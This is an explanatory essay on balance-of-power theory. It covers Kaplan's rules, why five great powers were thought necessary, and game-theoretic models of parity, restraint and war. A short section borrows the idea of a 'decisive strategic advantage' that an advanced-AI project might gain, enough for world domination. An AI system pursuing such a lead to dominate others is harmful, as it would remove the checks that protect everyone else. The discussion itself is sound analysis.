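# What five-actor balance-of-power rules assume, and whether an AI lead would break them

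## The five-actor rule and its three assumptions

A balance of power is a system of independent states in which coalitions form to stop any one state from dominating the rest. According to the theory, when one state grows much stronger than its neighbours, they set aside their quarrels and combine against it, since each prefers an unreliable ally to a master. The practice is much older than the theory. The Corinthians argued for it among the Greek city-states, the rulers of Florence and Milan made it deliberate policy in the fifteenth century, and the diplomats who wrote the Treaty of Utrecht in 1713 named it in the text. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, cite a legal definition of the phrase as a "just equilibrium" that keeps any nation from becoming strong enough to force its will on the others. They add that the phrase mixes a description of how states behave with a recommendation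 about how they should.

In 1964, Deutsch and Singer's *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* described the link between the number of actors and the stability of the system as one of the most widely accepted ideas about the balance of power. On this view, wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two great powers towards several. The American political scientist Morton Kaplan had already held, in his 1957 book *System and Process in International Politics*, that a balance of power needs at least five major states.

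Deutsch and Singer's version concerns war, whereas Kaplan's concerns whether the major states survive. A system is stable in his sense if they all continue to exist, even if its members fight often and move their borders a long way.

### Kaplan's six rules

Kaplan's book compares six types of international system, of which the balance of power is one. The economist Kenneth Boulding reviewed the book a year after it appeared. The balance-of-power type, wrote Boulding, in *Theoretical systems and political realities*, corresponds roughly to the Western world of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, with a small group of states (six or seven seems typical) of roughly equal size and strength. Kaplan called these states "essential actors", meaning the major states whose conduct the system depends on. He gave six rules for how they behave while the system lasts. In plain words:

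1. Try to increase your power, but negotiate for it rather than fight.
2. Fight rather than pass up a chance to increase your power.
3. Stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential actor.
4. Oppose any coalition or single state that tends towards predominance over the rest of the system.
5. Restrain any state that wants to organise the system under some authority or creed standing above the separate states.
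6. Let a defeated or restrained essential actor back in as an acceptable partner, or raise a formerly minor state to take the vacant place. Treat every essential actor as a possible partner.

A state that followed only the two rules on gaining power would be an ordinary predatory one. The other four rules limit what such states do to one another and which states they ally against.

Kaplan (1961) later explained in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics* that a model of the international system works in two ways. If the analyst takes the goals of states as given, the model yields predictions about what they will do. If the analyst leaves the goals open, the model yields advice on how a state should act if it wants to keep its independence. This is the same ambiguity as Campbell and Burns's, but Kaplan intends it. When a state breaks a rule, however,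 the double reading lets a defender of the theory say that the prediction failed, that the state made a mistake, or that it wanted something other than independence. Only the first of these counts against the theory.

Boulding's larger objection was that Kaplan does not explain how states come to accept the rules or what makes an actor essential. Poland in the eighteenth century "clearly did not make the club", and its neighbours divided it up. If an actor counts as essential only because other states have not destroyed it, then no state can ever break the rule against destroying essential actors. The rule has content only if we can identify the essential actors beforehand.

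### Why at least five

The argument for a minimum number of great powers starts from how few there are. In a large economy, the decisions of individual firms average out, and a change in one market usually doesn't affect the others. Kaplan pointed out that this averaging does not happen among great powers, of which there were only a handful in the nineteenth century. Great powers can also change the relations they operate under. Losing even one important state may therefore upset the whole system.

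Kaplan wanted several essential actors because, in his account, their survival and the limits on what they fight for depend on shifting, short-term alliances that states enter for their interests of the moment. States must be able to ally later with those they oppose now. If something outside the system, such as a lasting ideological hatred, keeps interfering with this reshuffling, Kaplan expected the other features of the system to change too. A statesman in such a system has a motive to limit his gains, because taking everything he can now may deprive him of a partner he will need later.

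More states mean more possible partners. The count below shows how quickly that number grows, assuming that all the states are equally strong and that a coalition wins if it holds more than half of the total power. The count illustrates the alliance argument, but Kaplan's 1961 article has no such calculation.

| Equal states | Smallest winning coalition | Number of such coalitions | Number left if two of the states refuse to ally |
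|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 states | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 states | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 states | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 states | 15 | 9 |

With three or four states, one permanent feud leaves only two possible minimal winning coalitions, and both need the states outside the feud. With five, the same feud leaves seven. The number jumps partly because five is odd and three states are enough for a majority.

This gives Kaplan's figure only limited support. The jump depends on the states being equal, which great powers never quite are. Having more potential partners also makes each one easier to replace, so a victor in a system of six may feel freer to destroy a loser than a victor in a system of three, who would be left with only one, possibly stronger, ally. We can't tell which effect is stronger by counting coalitions. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) showed that systems with any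 number of actors from two to five can be stable when one state's gain is always another's loss, so five is too high as a strict minimum for survival in at least that kind of model.

### Where the three assumptions sit

The five-actor rule works only under three assumptions: no state can defeat all the others combined, wars change shares of territory, resources or influence without destroying a major power, and defeated powers return as acceptable allies. Kaplan's rules contain all three, though one is only implied.

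The rule to oppose any actor that tends towards predominance depends on rough parity, the condition that no single actor can defeat all the others combined. Under this rule, states should resist, but resistance keeps the system going only if the resisters can win. Suppose each state's power is a share of the total, and assume for the moment that allies can simply add their shares. Then rough parity holds as long as no share exceeds one half. A state with more than half is predominant, and its opponents may still lose even if they all follow Kaplan's rule and join the coalition on the first day.

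Parity in this sense is much weaker than the rough equality Boulding described, and it does not depend on the number of states. Three states with 45, 35 and 20 per cent of the total satisfy it, although they fall short of Kaplan's minimum of five. Five states with shares of 52, 12, 12, 12 and 12 per cent meet that minimum but fail the parity condition. Game theorists later proved that in an important class of models the shares matter more than the number of states.

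Rough parity does not protect a state against a coalition. Among five equal states, any three hold 60 per cent of the total power, and the remaining two cannot beat them by force. Under Kaplan's rule, the two should oppose such a coalition anyway, which in practice means trying to get one of its members to leave. Until they succeed, their survival depends on the other three showing restraint.

That restraint is the assumption of limited war aims, which Kaplan states as the rule to stop fighting rather than eliminate an essential actor. It is in tension with the rule to fight rather than miss a chance of gain. A state that has nearly defeated a rival has such a chance, and Kaplan's rules direct it to take territory and then stop. In 1961 he did not claim to have shown that this is the wise choice. He described a statesman who must either limit his gains to preserve future alliances or grab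 as much as he can, and listed which course better protects his country's independence as an open question. He thought the answer might depend on how many nations there are and how strong each is, and on culture as well as strategy. He also wondered whether a system made up entirely of "power-mad" dictatorships would be forced into the same rules.

Readmission, the last of the six rules, addresses a problem that restraint in war doesn't solve. A defeated state can keep its army and most of its territory and still find that nobody will sign a treaty with it. The system then has one fewer potential ally, even though the state survives. Five equal states can form ten minimal winning coalitions, and any given state belongs to six of them, so excluding one state leaves four. Kaplan's rule also allows a minor state to be promoted to fill the gap, which suggests that he wanted to keep up the supply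 of partners rather than to be kind to the defeated. He also saw a reason to make exceptions. If a revolutionary dictator threatens the whole system, the other states might be wise to combine against him at once and punish his country more harshly than usual, though Kaplan raised this as an open question too.

Parity is a condition on capabilities, while limited aims and readmission are rules of conduct, and they can fail for different reasons. A new weapon, a faster-growing economy or a lucky inheritance can push one state past half of total capabilities without anybody breaking a rule. States can also break the rules while capabilities stay even, because a government hates or fears its enemy, or has to satisfy a public that does. When capabilities are roughly equal, the other states can still combine to stop one that breaks the rules, but once a state is predominant, no combination is strong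 enough, and the others depend on what it chooses to do.

Each kind of failure can also cause the other. A winner that destroys a rival and absorbs its resources breaches the rules of conduct and increases its own capabilities, and a few such wars can produce a predominant state in a system that began in balance. Predominance then weakens the main reason for good conduct, because a state that spared its enemies in case it needed them as allies has no such motive once it no longer needs allies.

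Boulding thought Kaplan had looked for the causes in the wrong place. He argued that the book's major gap was its failure to explain what determines the size of states, which should have been "the cornerstone of the whole edifice". He compared states to firms. If large firms are unwieldy, a market holds many small ones. If something removes that handicap, the larger firms absorb the smaller until there are a few, then two, and perhaps finally a monopoly. He thought states stay small mostly because communication breaks down in large organisations, so better communication should produce fewer and larger states, possibly ending in a single one. In 1958 he suspected that only a world state might still be viable. That guess now looks wrong, since Kaplan counted about a hundred nations in 1961 and the United Nations now has 193 members. But his general argument is still useful. On his view, the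 number of great powers results from technology and organisation, and a change in either could alter both the number and the shares, whatever rules the states had been following.

### What Kaplan claimed for the rule in 1961

As Kaplan worded it, the five-actor rule is a fact about his model, though textbook versions can make it look like a finding about history. In a footnote to the 1961 article, he listed several things that one might call regularities: that 2 is the first whole number greater than 1, that winter follows autumn, and that at least five essential actors go along with the essential rules "of my 'balance of power' model". He spent most of the article explaining why it would be hard to find out whether the rule is also true of states.

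Nobody had proved that self-interested states would settle into the behaviour the rules describe. Kaplan had argued for this "heuristically", by which he meant that his argument ordered experience convincingly without demonstrating anything. He wrote that "no game model yet exists" from which the conclusion follows. A computer proof would have had to cover every strategy and counter-strategy for every way of dividing the spoils, which the machines of the time could not do. As a stopgap, Kaplan, Burns and Quandt had invented a competitive game for people to play, in *Theoretical analysis of the "balance of power"*, but nobody had yet used it systematically.

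Kaplan also allowed that the result might be false. There might be no best strategy that leads to a stable system. Or the formal solution might let one player, at some stage, secure dominance through "unavoidable and unpredictable momentary advantages". In that case the system would last only until a player noticed the opportunity and took it. Kaplan remarked that if a player did so and opponents could not prevent it even with the best possible replies, the event would confirm a theory that had predicted it.

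He mentioned the same danger in discussing history. He wrote that some systems among the Greek city-states, the Italian city-states and the European powers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may prove stable and others not; "for instance, a 'roll-up' may occur". He did not define the term, which presumably means one power absorbing the others in turn. He proposed to look for what distinguished the systems that lasted from those that did not, then build that difference into the game and see whether it produced the same collapse.

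The theory is hard to test against the historical record because its terms are loose. Kaplan admitted that national capability is an even fuzzier idea than gross national product, so whether a state near the halfway mark falls above or below it may depend on who measures. He also asked, "When is an objective limited?" but gave no criterion. Britain in the 1930s increased its armaments and took some steps against Germany, all of them inadequate. An analyst could count that as following the rule against predominance or as breaking it. Kaplan himself warned of the danger of fudging the theory to fit almost any set of facts. This seems to me a fair reason to treat five as a hypothesis and to put more weight on the conditions behind it, which one can at least state exactly.

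### An actor that can defeat all the rest

Kaplan's player with a momentary advantage resembles an actor with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA), a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Bostrom was thinking of a project developing advanced AI, which might gain such a lead over everyone else at once if it pulled far enough ahead of its competitors.

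A DSA requires more than predominance, because dominating the world requires winning without ruinous losses and keeping control afterwards. A state with 51 per cent of the world's power is predominant by definition, but it might manage neither. An actor can therefore end rough parity and still be far from a DSA, though any actor with a DSA has ended it. Neither predominance nor a DSA determines what the leader will do, since even an actor able to dominate the world could choose not to.

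Kaplan's list of systems includes both extremes. In the hierarchical system, one universal actor absorbs virtually all the others, and a leader who used a DSA to the full would produce something close to this. In the "unit veto" system, any state, however small, has weapons that can destroy any other before it is destroyed. A state could then hold far more than half of the world's wealth and soldiers and still be unable to defeat the rest safely. Adding up shares of power is therefore a poor guide to who can defeat whom, and the assumption that allies can simply pool their strength is of little use.

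Between these extremes, five is a plausible number because it gives each state several possible partners and gives each winner a reason to spare the loser. Both reasons hold only if a coalition can still beat the strongest state. If one actor can defeat all the others together, neither reason applies, however many others there are.

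## Game theory on parity: why shares matter more than numbers

Kaplan wrote in 1961 that no game model yet supported his rules. In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the American political scientist William Riker published a model that undermined them. In his simple majority game, each player holds some resources, any coalition with more than half of the total wins, and the winners take everything the losers have. If the players are states, no system is stable, whatever its size.

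Suppose A holds 120 units, B 100 and C 80. B and C together have 180, so they can defeat A and share its 120 units equally, which leaves B with 160 and C with 140. B is now stronger and can take the rest. The other pairings also end with one state holding everything. A system of five or ten states shrinks too, though it takes longer, because at each stage some majority can gain by destroying the minority. The process stops early only if the last two states are exactly equal.

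C might foresee all this and refuse to help B. But Riker's game belongs to cooperative game theory, in which the members of a coalition can make binding agreements. B can therefore make an enforceable promise to leave C alone, so C joins and A is lost. Wagner, who found that systems of two to five states can be stable, traced the fault in Riker's argument to the assumption that promises are binding, not to treating one side's gain as the other's loss or having the players meet only once. States have nobody above them to enforce their treaties, and in Wagner's model this helps to protect the victims of a coalition.

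### Threats and counterthreats

In their 1986 article *A Theory of the Balance of Power*, Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook kept Riker's arithmetic but let the intended victim bargain. In *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* (1989), Niou, Ordeshook and Rose reduced the set-up to one explicit rule, that any player can overcome a weaker adversary.

The states have resources r₁, r₂ and so on, which total R. A coalition's strength is the sum of its members' resources. When two sides fight, the stronger side always wins, so a coalition with more than R/2 can beat all the other states together. Every state wants as many resources as it can get, but above all it wants to survive. It will therefore never agree to a division that gives another state more than R/2, since that state could then take everything.

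In this model, a threat is a proposal by a winning coalition to take resources from one or more outsiders and divide them so that every member gains. A target can reply with a counterthreat, which proposes another winning coalition that includes itself and at least one of the attackers, and gives those attackers more than they would get from the original plan. The counterthreat is viable if the attackers left out of the new deal cannot outbid it.

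In a hypothetical system of five states with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, R is 300 and a coalition needs more than 150. A (120) and B (50) threaten to divide up E (40), taking 20 units each, which would leave A with 140 and B with 70. E can reply by offering A 30 units. That would give A 150 units instead of 140, and A and E together are strong enough to carry out the deal against everyone else. B cannot top the offer, because any further gain would make A predominant, and no state, including B, would help with that. E loses three-quarters of its resources but survives with 10 units, so the system is stable in the sense that every member still exists.

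E had bargaining power because A could win with E but not alone. In the 1986 model, a state is essential if it belongs to at least one winning coalition that would lose without it. The theorem is that a system is stable if and only if every state in it is essential. Kaplan used the word "essential" more loosely.

An inessential state is in danger because every winning coalition it might join would also win without it. It cannot save itself by offering the other members part of what it has, because they can take all of it.

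Proving that essential states survive is harder, because not all of them can raise a rival to exactly half the total. Five states with 60 units each are all essential, but none can raise another to 150 by itself. If three of them threaten the other two, a target has to win over two of the attackers by offering them a larger share at the expense of the third. The third attacker can then make a counter-offer. No plan to destroy an essential state is final, because it can always be countered.

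The definition also answers Boulding's complaint that Kaplan gave no way to recognise an essential actor except by seeing who survived. Anyone who knows the shares can work out who is essential before a war starts.

The 1989 book has separate chapters on "system stability", which means that every state survives, and "resource stability", which means that every state keeps its share of resources. Shares stop moving when one state holds exactly half of all resources (R/2). That state can't beat the others combined, since they are as strong as it is, but any gain would make it predominant. Every other state therefore has a reason to avoid any war in which that state might gain resources.

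Niou and Ordeshook (1990) later rebuilt the model in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* as a sequence of moves with no outside enforcement of agreements. They concluded that in at least one world a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty, and they compared that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, summarise the 1990 version as requiring one actor to control exactly half of the resources. This requirement makes more sense as the point where bargaining ends than as a condition for survival, which almost no real system would meet. A threatened state can bring the system to that point by giving resources away, as E did.

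### Same number of states, different results

The theorem lets us compare systems with the same number of members. Each system below has 300 units in total. The middle column lists the minimal winning coalitions, which would lose if any one member left.

| Resources of A, B, C and so on | Minimal winning coalitions | Essential states |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 50, 50, 40, 40 | A with any one other state; B, C, D and E together | All five |
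| 100, 100, 90, 5, 5 | Any two of A, B and C | A, B and C |
| 160, 50, 40, 30, 20 | A alone | A |
| 120, 100, 80 | Any two states | All three |

In the system where state A has 120 units, it is more than twice as strong as any other state, yet no state is disposable. A needs a partner, and any of the other four will do. Those four can beat A only if they all stick together, so each is also essential to the coalition against A.

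The distribution 100, 100, 90, 5, 5 looks more even at the top, but D and E never make the difference between winning and losing. A, B and C could divide D and E's ten units equally among themselves, and no state strong enough to object would lose anything. The example shows that adding small members to a system doesn't help to balance it. It doesn't refute Kaplan's rule, because he probably wouldn't have counted such small states as major ones.

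Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, was more optimistic about disposable states. He distinguished two assumptions that earlier writers had treated as one. If every threatened country must itself be able to serve as a crucial partner in deterring the threat, then members of minimum winning coalitions lose no resources. If it is enough that some coalition is available to deter any threat, countries outside those coalitions lose no resources either. A might defend D, for example, to stop B from absorbing it. But this protection requires the large states to disagree, because if A, B and C plan the partition together, no coalition is left to deter them and the assumption fails.

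A has 160 units and the other four states have 140 combined, so A wins alone and no other state can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Dividing the 140 units among fourteen states of ten units each, or merging them into a single rival, would not change this.

The three-state system of 120, 100 and 80 passes the test that this five-state system fails, because any two of its members can beat the third and none can win alone. Any three-state system passes as long as no state holds more than half the total, so rough parity is enough to make every state essential. With four or more states, rough parity is still necessary but no longer enough, as the two states with five units each illustrate. By this theorem, three is a safer number than five, because with rough parity among three states, there is none that the others can do without.

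### Wagner's game

Wagner also favoured three actors, for different reasons. Contrary to much of the literature, he found that a three-actor system is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable. Each type of system he studied has at least one distribution of power that brings peace as well as survival, and the more stable of these peaceful distributions have unequal shares. This goes against the common picture of a balance among equals, which Boulding had used to describe Kaplan's system.

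A system of two states is much more fragile, because if the larger side always wins, only an exact tie protects both. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) finds the same difference between two and three members in a model of ruling groups. Under simple majority rule, coalitions of three or more can be self-enforcing, but coalitions of two are not, except in special cases.

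Wagner's game is noncooperative, which means no state can make a binding promise. It is also in extensive form, so the states move in turn and each sees the earlier moves before choosing. When two states attack a third, the victim may direct its forces against one attacker and leave the other unopposed. The unopposed attacker then absorbs the victim's resources while its partner is fighting. If this goes on too long, the unopposed attacker will pass R/2 and can take everything, so at some point its partner does better to turn against it.

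How much the victim has left by then depends on how fast an unopposed attacker can absorb resources and how long states need to redirect their forces. Wagner conceded that this exact result was somewhat artificial. He cared more about the general point that victims keep their independence partly because their attackers cannot stop each other from taking too much. He suggested the US-Soviet quarrel over the division of Germany as a possible example.

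The same mechanism explains his finding that conflict of interest promotes stability and his warning that a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce it. Two attackers who could commit to a fair split could eliminate their victim without fearing each other.

The 1986 model differs from Wagner's mainly in allowing voluntary transfers, where E saved itself by giving A 30 units. Niou and the political scientist Robert Powell each pointed out to Wagner that a victim would lose less by giving the unopposed attacker just enough to reach R/2 than by fighting, and so would prefer to do that. Wagner replied that this works only if the other attacker has no chance to respond before the transfer is complete.

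Suppose that A has 120 units, B has 100 and C has 80, and that A and B attack C. If C gives A 30 units all at once, the shares become 150, 100 and 50, and A cannot gain more without becoming predominant. B has gained nothing and now faces a state with half the system's power. If B can act during the transfer, B and C can combine their 180 units against A's 120, and both prefer to do so. A threatened state can therefore protect itself by giving up resources only if it can transfer them quickly. This seems easier with money or a treaty than with territory, which takes time to hand over.

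### What the number of actors still does

The number of states does affect how hard it is to become predominant. If one of n equal actors grows while the others stay the same, it becomes predominant once it is more than n − 1 times as strong as each of them. It must more than double its strength among three actors, more than quadruple it among five, and increase it more than eightfold among nine.

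Each extra doubling of one state's power takes more new states to guard against than the one before. Going from three equal states to five protects the system against one more doubling by a single member. Protecting against the next doubling would take four more states, and the one after that would take another eight. A state that conquers and fully absorbs its neighbours reaches half the total power faster. It needs to absorb only one neighbour in a system of three equal states, or two in a system of five.

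The n − 1 rule applies only when the actors start out equal. Otherwise, predominance depends on how much the leader has compared with all its rivals combined. In the five-state system of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, A becomes predominant if it grows by more than half, to over 180 units, while the others stay the same. The threshold is the same in the three-state system of 120, 100 and 80, because A's rivals also hold 180 units in total. Once a leader holds more than half of the total, the number of its rivals has no effect in this kind of model.

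In the 1986 model, bargaining can take a state up to R/2 but not beyond, since no partner will agree to the last step. A state can pass R/2 only through something other than bargaining. Arthur Burns interpreted the classic theory similarly in a passage that Niou, Ordeshook and Rose quote at the head of their chapter. On his reading, politics alone always tends towards a stable equilibrium when there are more than two powers, and only changes from outside the political process can upset it. Economic growth is one such change, and Horowitz includes it among the things that can make the balancing mechanism fail.

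### Whether strength adds up

All these results treat an alliance of 50, 50, 40 and 40 as a single force of 180. Real allies have separate commands, and each would rather another did the fighting. Suppose a coalition can use only a fraction e of its combined resources. A leader with a share s of the total then beats all the rest if s > e(1 − s), or s > e/(1 + e). This threshold is one half if allies lose nothing by combining (e = 1), 44 per cent if they lose a fifth of their strength, and a third if they lose half.

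In the system of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, the four smaller states can lose up to a third of their joint strength before A matches them. If they lose more, A is predominant in practice with only 40 per cent of the resources, and the theorem gives the wrong answer.

If rivals can use only a fraction e of their combined strength, a rising actor among n equals can match them by growing to e(n − 1) times its original strength, rather than n − 1 times. For example, four rivals who lose a quarter of their strength through poor coordination are only as strong as three who lose none. If large alliances coordinate less well than small ones, as seems likely, they lose some of the protection that their numbers provide.

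Resource shares can also understate a weak state's ability to defend itself. Mountains or an ocean may let it hold out against a much stronger state, and with nuclear weapons, as in Kaplan's unit veto system, shares no longer predict who can defeat whom. Horowitz lists offensive technological advantages among the causes of balance-of-power failure, along with technological and political rigidities that stop states from choosing their allies freely. A state that cannot reach the battlefield, or whose public will not tolerate a certain partner, adds nothing to a coalition, whatever its resources.

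### Whether the stronger side wins

In Riker's game and the 1986 model, a side with 151 units always beats one with 149. Polborn and Polborn replace this certainty with a probability. If the attackers have total strength a and the defenders d, the attackers win with probability

a^α / (a^α + d^α),

where α measures how much strength counts. When α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. When α is 1, a side with twice the strength is twice as likely to win.

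Under the formula, a state's chance of winning rises smoothly as its share passes one half. The leader with 160 units, facing all four rivals with 140, wins 53 per cent of the time if α is 1, 57 per cent if it is 2, and 79 per cent if it is 10. A leader with 120 units against a combined 180 still has a 31 per cent chance when α is 2. A state just past half is therefore hardly safer than one just short of it, and a reckless government might take on the whole system without being predominant.

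Chance also changes which coalitions are worth joining. The game in Polborn and Polborn has three players. In peace, each receives a benefit equal to its share of power. In war, the losers get nothing and drop out, and the winners may then turn on each other. With strengths of 120, 100 and 80 and α equal to 2, the two weaker players beat the strongest 69 per cent of the time. If they win, they fight each other. Counting both rounds, attacking the strongest raises the middle player's expected share of the total benefit from 33 to 42 per cent, and the weakest player's from 26.7 to 27.0 per cent.

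When α is 4, the result of a fight depends more on strength. The weakest player now expects to lose the second fight too often, so it turns down the middle player's proposal to attack. But the middle player can attack the strongest anyway. The weakest can then expect 24 per cent if it joins in, but only 21 per cent if it stays out, because it would probably have to face the strongest alone afterwards. It joins, although it would have preferred peace, and the middle player can expect 59 per cent. So the same shares that make every state essential in the 1986 theorem lead to war at both values of α.

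Polborn and Polborn find that this is typical, since for most values of α no division of power among three players is stable. A division can be stable only if all three players differ substantially in power and α is neither too high nor too low. Players who are close to equal have the most to gain from ganging up on one another, which agrees with Wagner's view that inequality is more stable than equality.

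These results tell us more about military juntas than about states, and the paper says it is not meant to address war between states directly. Its players cannot hand over resources to avoid a fight, so a threatened player cannot save itself as E did. A player that loses a fight is also eliminated, while a defeated state may lose only a province. Both features, along with chance, make the game harsher than the one in the 1986 article. Still, the calculation shows how much the theorem depends on victory being certain. If the possible gain is large enough, partners can attack an essential state even when they know they might lose.

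### What the states know about each other

Wagner distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that his game assumes. Perfect information means that each player knows what the others have already done when it chooses. Complete information means that everyone knows the structure of the game, including what each player has and wants. Governments have neither, and near the halfway mark small errors are dangerous. In the first example, E gave A 30 units because it believed A had 120. If A really had 125, the gift would take it to 155, past the halfway mark and enough to destroy E and everyone else.

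Uncertainty does the most damage when governments like to take risks. Horowitz lists that combination as one cause of failure and conflict-averse preferences as another. A risk-loving government may attack in the hope that a rival is weaker than it looks, and conflict-averse governments may not join the coalition that is supposed to stop the attacker.

But better information would not be enough to prevent war. According to the standard bargaining theory of war, two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises should never fight, because war destroys something they could have shared. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) showed that this conclusion depends on there being only two states. With three, war can be an equilibrium even when information is complete and all three can commit to a deal.

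A simple example suggests why a third state makes agreement harder. If three equal states share 300 units, and any two are sure to win a war against the third that destroys 30, the victors would have 270 between them. A peaceful division would therefore have to give every pair at least 270, or 810 across the three pairs. But each state belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares always add up to 600. No division can satisfy every pair unless war would destroy at least a third of the total.

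This result is about peace, so it does not contradict a theorem about survival. Gallop includes the number of actors among the factors that affect the risk of war, so the number may matter more for how often states fight than for whether they survive.

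## Game theory on restraint: why winners would spare losers

Since rough parity doesn't protect a minority of states from a majority, the minority's survival depends on the majority's restraint. Niou and Ordeshook asked whether self-interest is enough to keep a system stable when states have no government above them, or whether stability also needs restraints from the many other ties between countries. If self-interest is enough, limited war aims and the readmission of defeated states may follow from parity; otherwise, a system can have well-balanced shares and still destroy its members.

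### The next victim

Kaplan argues for restraint on the grounds that a state thinking one war ahead should refuse to help another become predominant. A state close to predominance often can't reach it alone, so it offers a partner a share of the spoils. Once the partner has helped it past half of the total power, no coalition is strong enough to protect the partner, which becomes the next victim.

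Soviet politics in the 1920s roughly followed this pattern. Kamenev and Zinoviev helped Stalin keep Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. Stalin then broke with them and removed them with the help of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, and a few years later turned on those three too. Kaplan's argument is about what a far-sighted partner should do, but people afraid of a rival today may not look that far ahead.

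In Niou and Ordeshook's 1986 model, every state does look that far ahead. That is why E could save itself in the system of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 by giving 30 units to A. The gift brought A to exactly half the total, and no state would help it gain any more. E had only 10 units left, but it was still essential in the game-theoretic sense, because A and E together could beat the other three just as surely as A and B could beat C, D and E.

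Kaplan's statesman limits his gains because he may want the loser as an ally later. In the game, the loser survives even though nobody chose to spare it. Actor A would take actor E's last 10 units, but it can't find another actor to help.

Fear of being next also fails to rule out some wars. A and B could destroy D and E and take their 80 units, 30 for A and 50 for B. A would then have 150, B 100 and C 50, so two of the five states would have disappeared without any state becoming predominant. D and E can prevent this only by bargaining. If they give A the same 30 units, A has nothing to gain from the war, and B can't form a winning coalition without A. Wagner's objection to such transfers implies that D and E have to make this one quickly.

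### Why the model needs readmission

A state that loses everything in this model never comes back, and no minor state can rise to take its place, so the model can't test Kaplan's rule about restoring or replacing a defeated actor. A state that survives returns to normal relations at once. E can make a deal with A immediately after A has threatened to divide it up. Real victors have to decide whether to let a defeated state return to normal relations, as the powers that defeated Napoleon did with France.

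The survival result depends on this forgiveness. Suppose the other four states refuse ever to deal with A. They have 180 units against its 120, so they can destroy it and take 30 units each, which leaves two of them with 80 and two with 70. Normally, A would break up the coalition by offering one member a better deal, but here no member would accept. The strongest state is destroyed even though no rival started with more than a sixth of the total.

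Limited war aims follow from parity if the threatened state is essential and the others are still willing to bargain with it. Readmission doesn't follow from the model, which assumes that any state can ally with any other. If hatred or ideology shuts a state out, the others no longer have a self-interested reason to spare it and may even have one to destroy it.

### Whether other states oppose the stronger side

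The next-victim argument also requires states to recognise the danger and act on it. Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist theorist, held in 1979 that balances of power tend to form whether or not states intend them to. Robert Powell examined the claim in 1999 using a three-state model. He concluded that there is no general tendency to balance, according to *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics* (Özgüler, 2013).

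When one state attacks another, a third can help the victim, join the attacker or wait. Helping the victim may mean losing alongside it. Joining the attacker is safer in the short run and brings a share of the gains, but it leaves the third state with a stronger neighbour. The weakest player in Polborn and Polborn's game faced this kind of choice and joined an attack it would have preferred nobody to start. Niou and Zeigler modelled enemies that ally against a common threat and likewise found that allies do not uniformly prefer either balancing or bandwagoning (siding with the stronger party).

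Niou and Zeigler's model gives more reason for optimism once such an alliance exists. In the model, allies who distrust each other commit more resources to the fight and leave less of it to their partners, so they are more likely to win. Weaker allies commit a larger share of their resources than stronger ones. Distrust may therefore harm a coalition against a would-be conqueror less than one would expect, provided that the coalition forms.

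Özgüler's own model gives Waltz some support. In peacetime, each state divides its resources among the rivals it guards against. If all states are cautious and maximize their security, each pair ends up committing equal resources against each other, which leaves all states equally insecure. In the system of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, for example, A could set 35 units against each of B and C and 25 against each of D and E. Each rival would match A's allocation and have 15 units left. B and C could use theirs to offset each other, and so could D and E.

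This matching is impossible if one state has more resources than all the others combined, so Özgüler limits his result to a world without a hegemon. Even there, he calls the equilibrium precarious, and harder to reach with many great powers than with two. His model covers how states prepare for trouble in peacetime, so it doesn't contradict Powell's finding about whom they help when an attack comes.

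Powell's result weakens Kaplan's argument more. A state that refuses to help a near-predominant power gains little if another state agrees to help. Refusing makes the most sense when each potential partner expects the others to refuse too, and in Powell's model self-interest does not always lead states to refuse.

### Promises a rising state cannot keep

So far, resources have changed hands only through war or gifts, but a state can also become stronger by growing, which gives its rivals a different reason to abandon restraint. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two states would fight when a peaceful division could leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a good bargain exists but one side would later have a reason to break it.

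Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 unit a year, and each values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now. Holding the whole prize for ever is then worth 10 units. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year on. Each side loses 1 unit by fighting, and the winner keeps the whole prize.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of 10 units, minus a war cost of 1, which leaves 5. If it waits, it can expect only 30 per cent of 10 from a war, minus 1, which leaves 2. The rising state can then demand 80 per cent of the prize every year, and the declining state will do no better by fighting. Even if the rising state gives up the entire prize this year, the declining state gets 1 unit now and 2 from next year on, which it values today at 1.8. The total of 2.8 is less than the 5 it expects from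 fighting now, so it attacks.

Both would have preferred a permanent deal. If the declining state received between 50 and 70 per cent of the prize every year, each side would do at least as well as in a war. The rising state can't make that promise believable, because next year it will be able to demand more. In general, the declining state attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it gives to next year's benefits. A large shift in power makes an attack more likely, and a costly war makes it less likely.

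War can start even if neither state is aggressive, both know the odds and each other's motives, and both would like to avoid the damage of a war. The declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. As Fearon points out, it needn't expect its rival to attack later.

Fearon applies this to July 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pressed harder anyway, so the promise would have been worthless. Fearon doubts that this reasoning produced the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. More plausibly, it made them more willing to risk war.

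The same problem affects gifts like the one that saved E. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union, and one of its main reasons was fear that Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal led to war. E could safely strengthen A because the rest of the system would stop A at half, but Finland had no such assurance that others would stop the Soviet Union.

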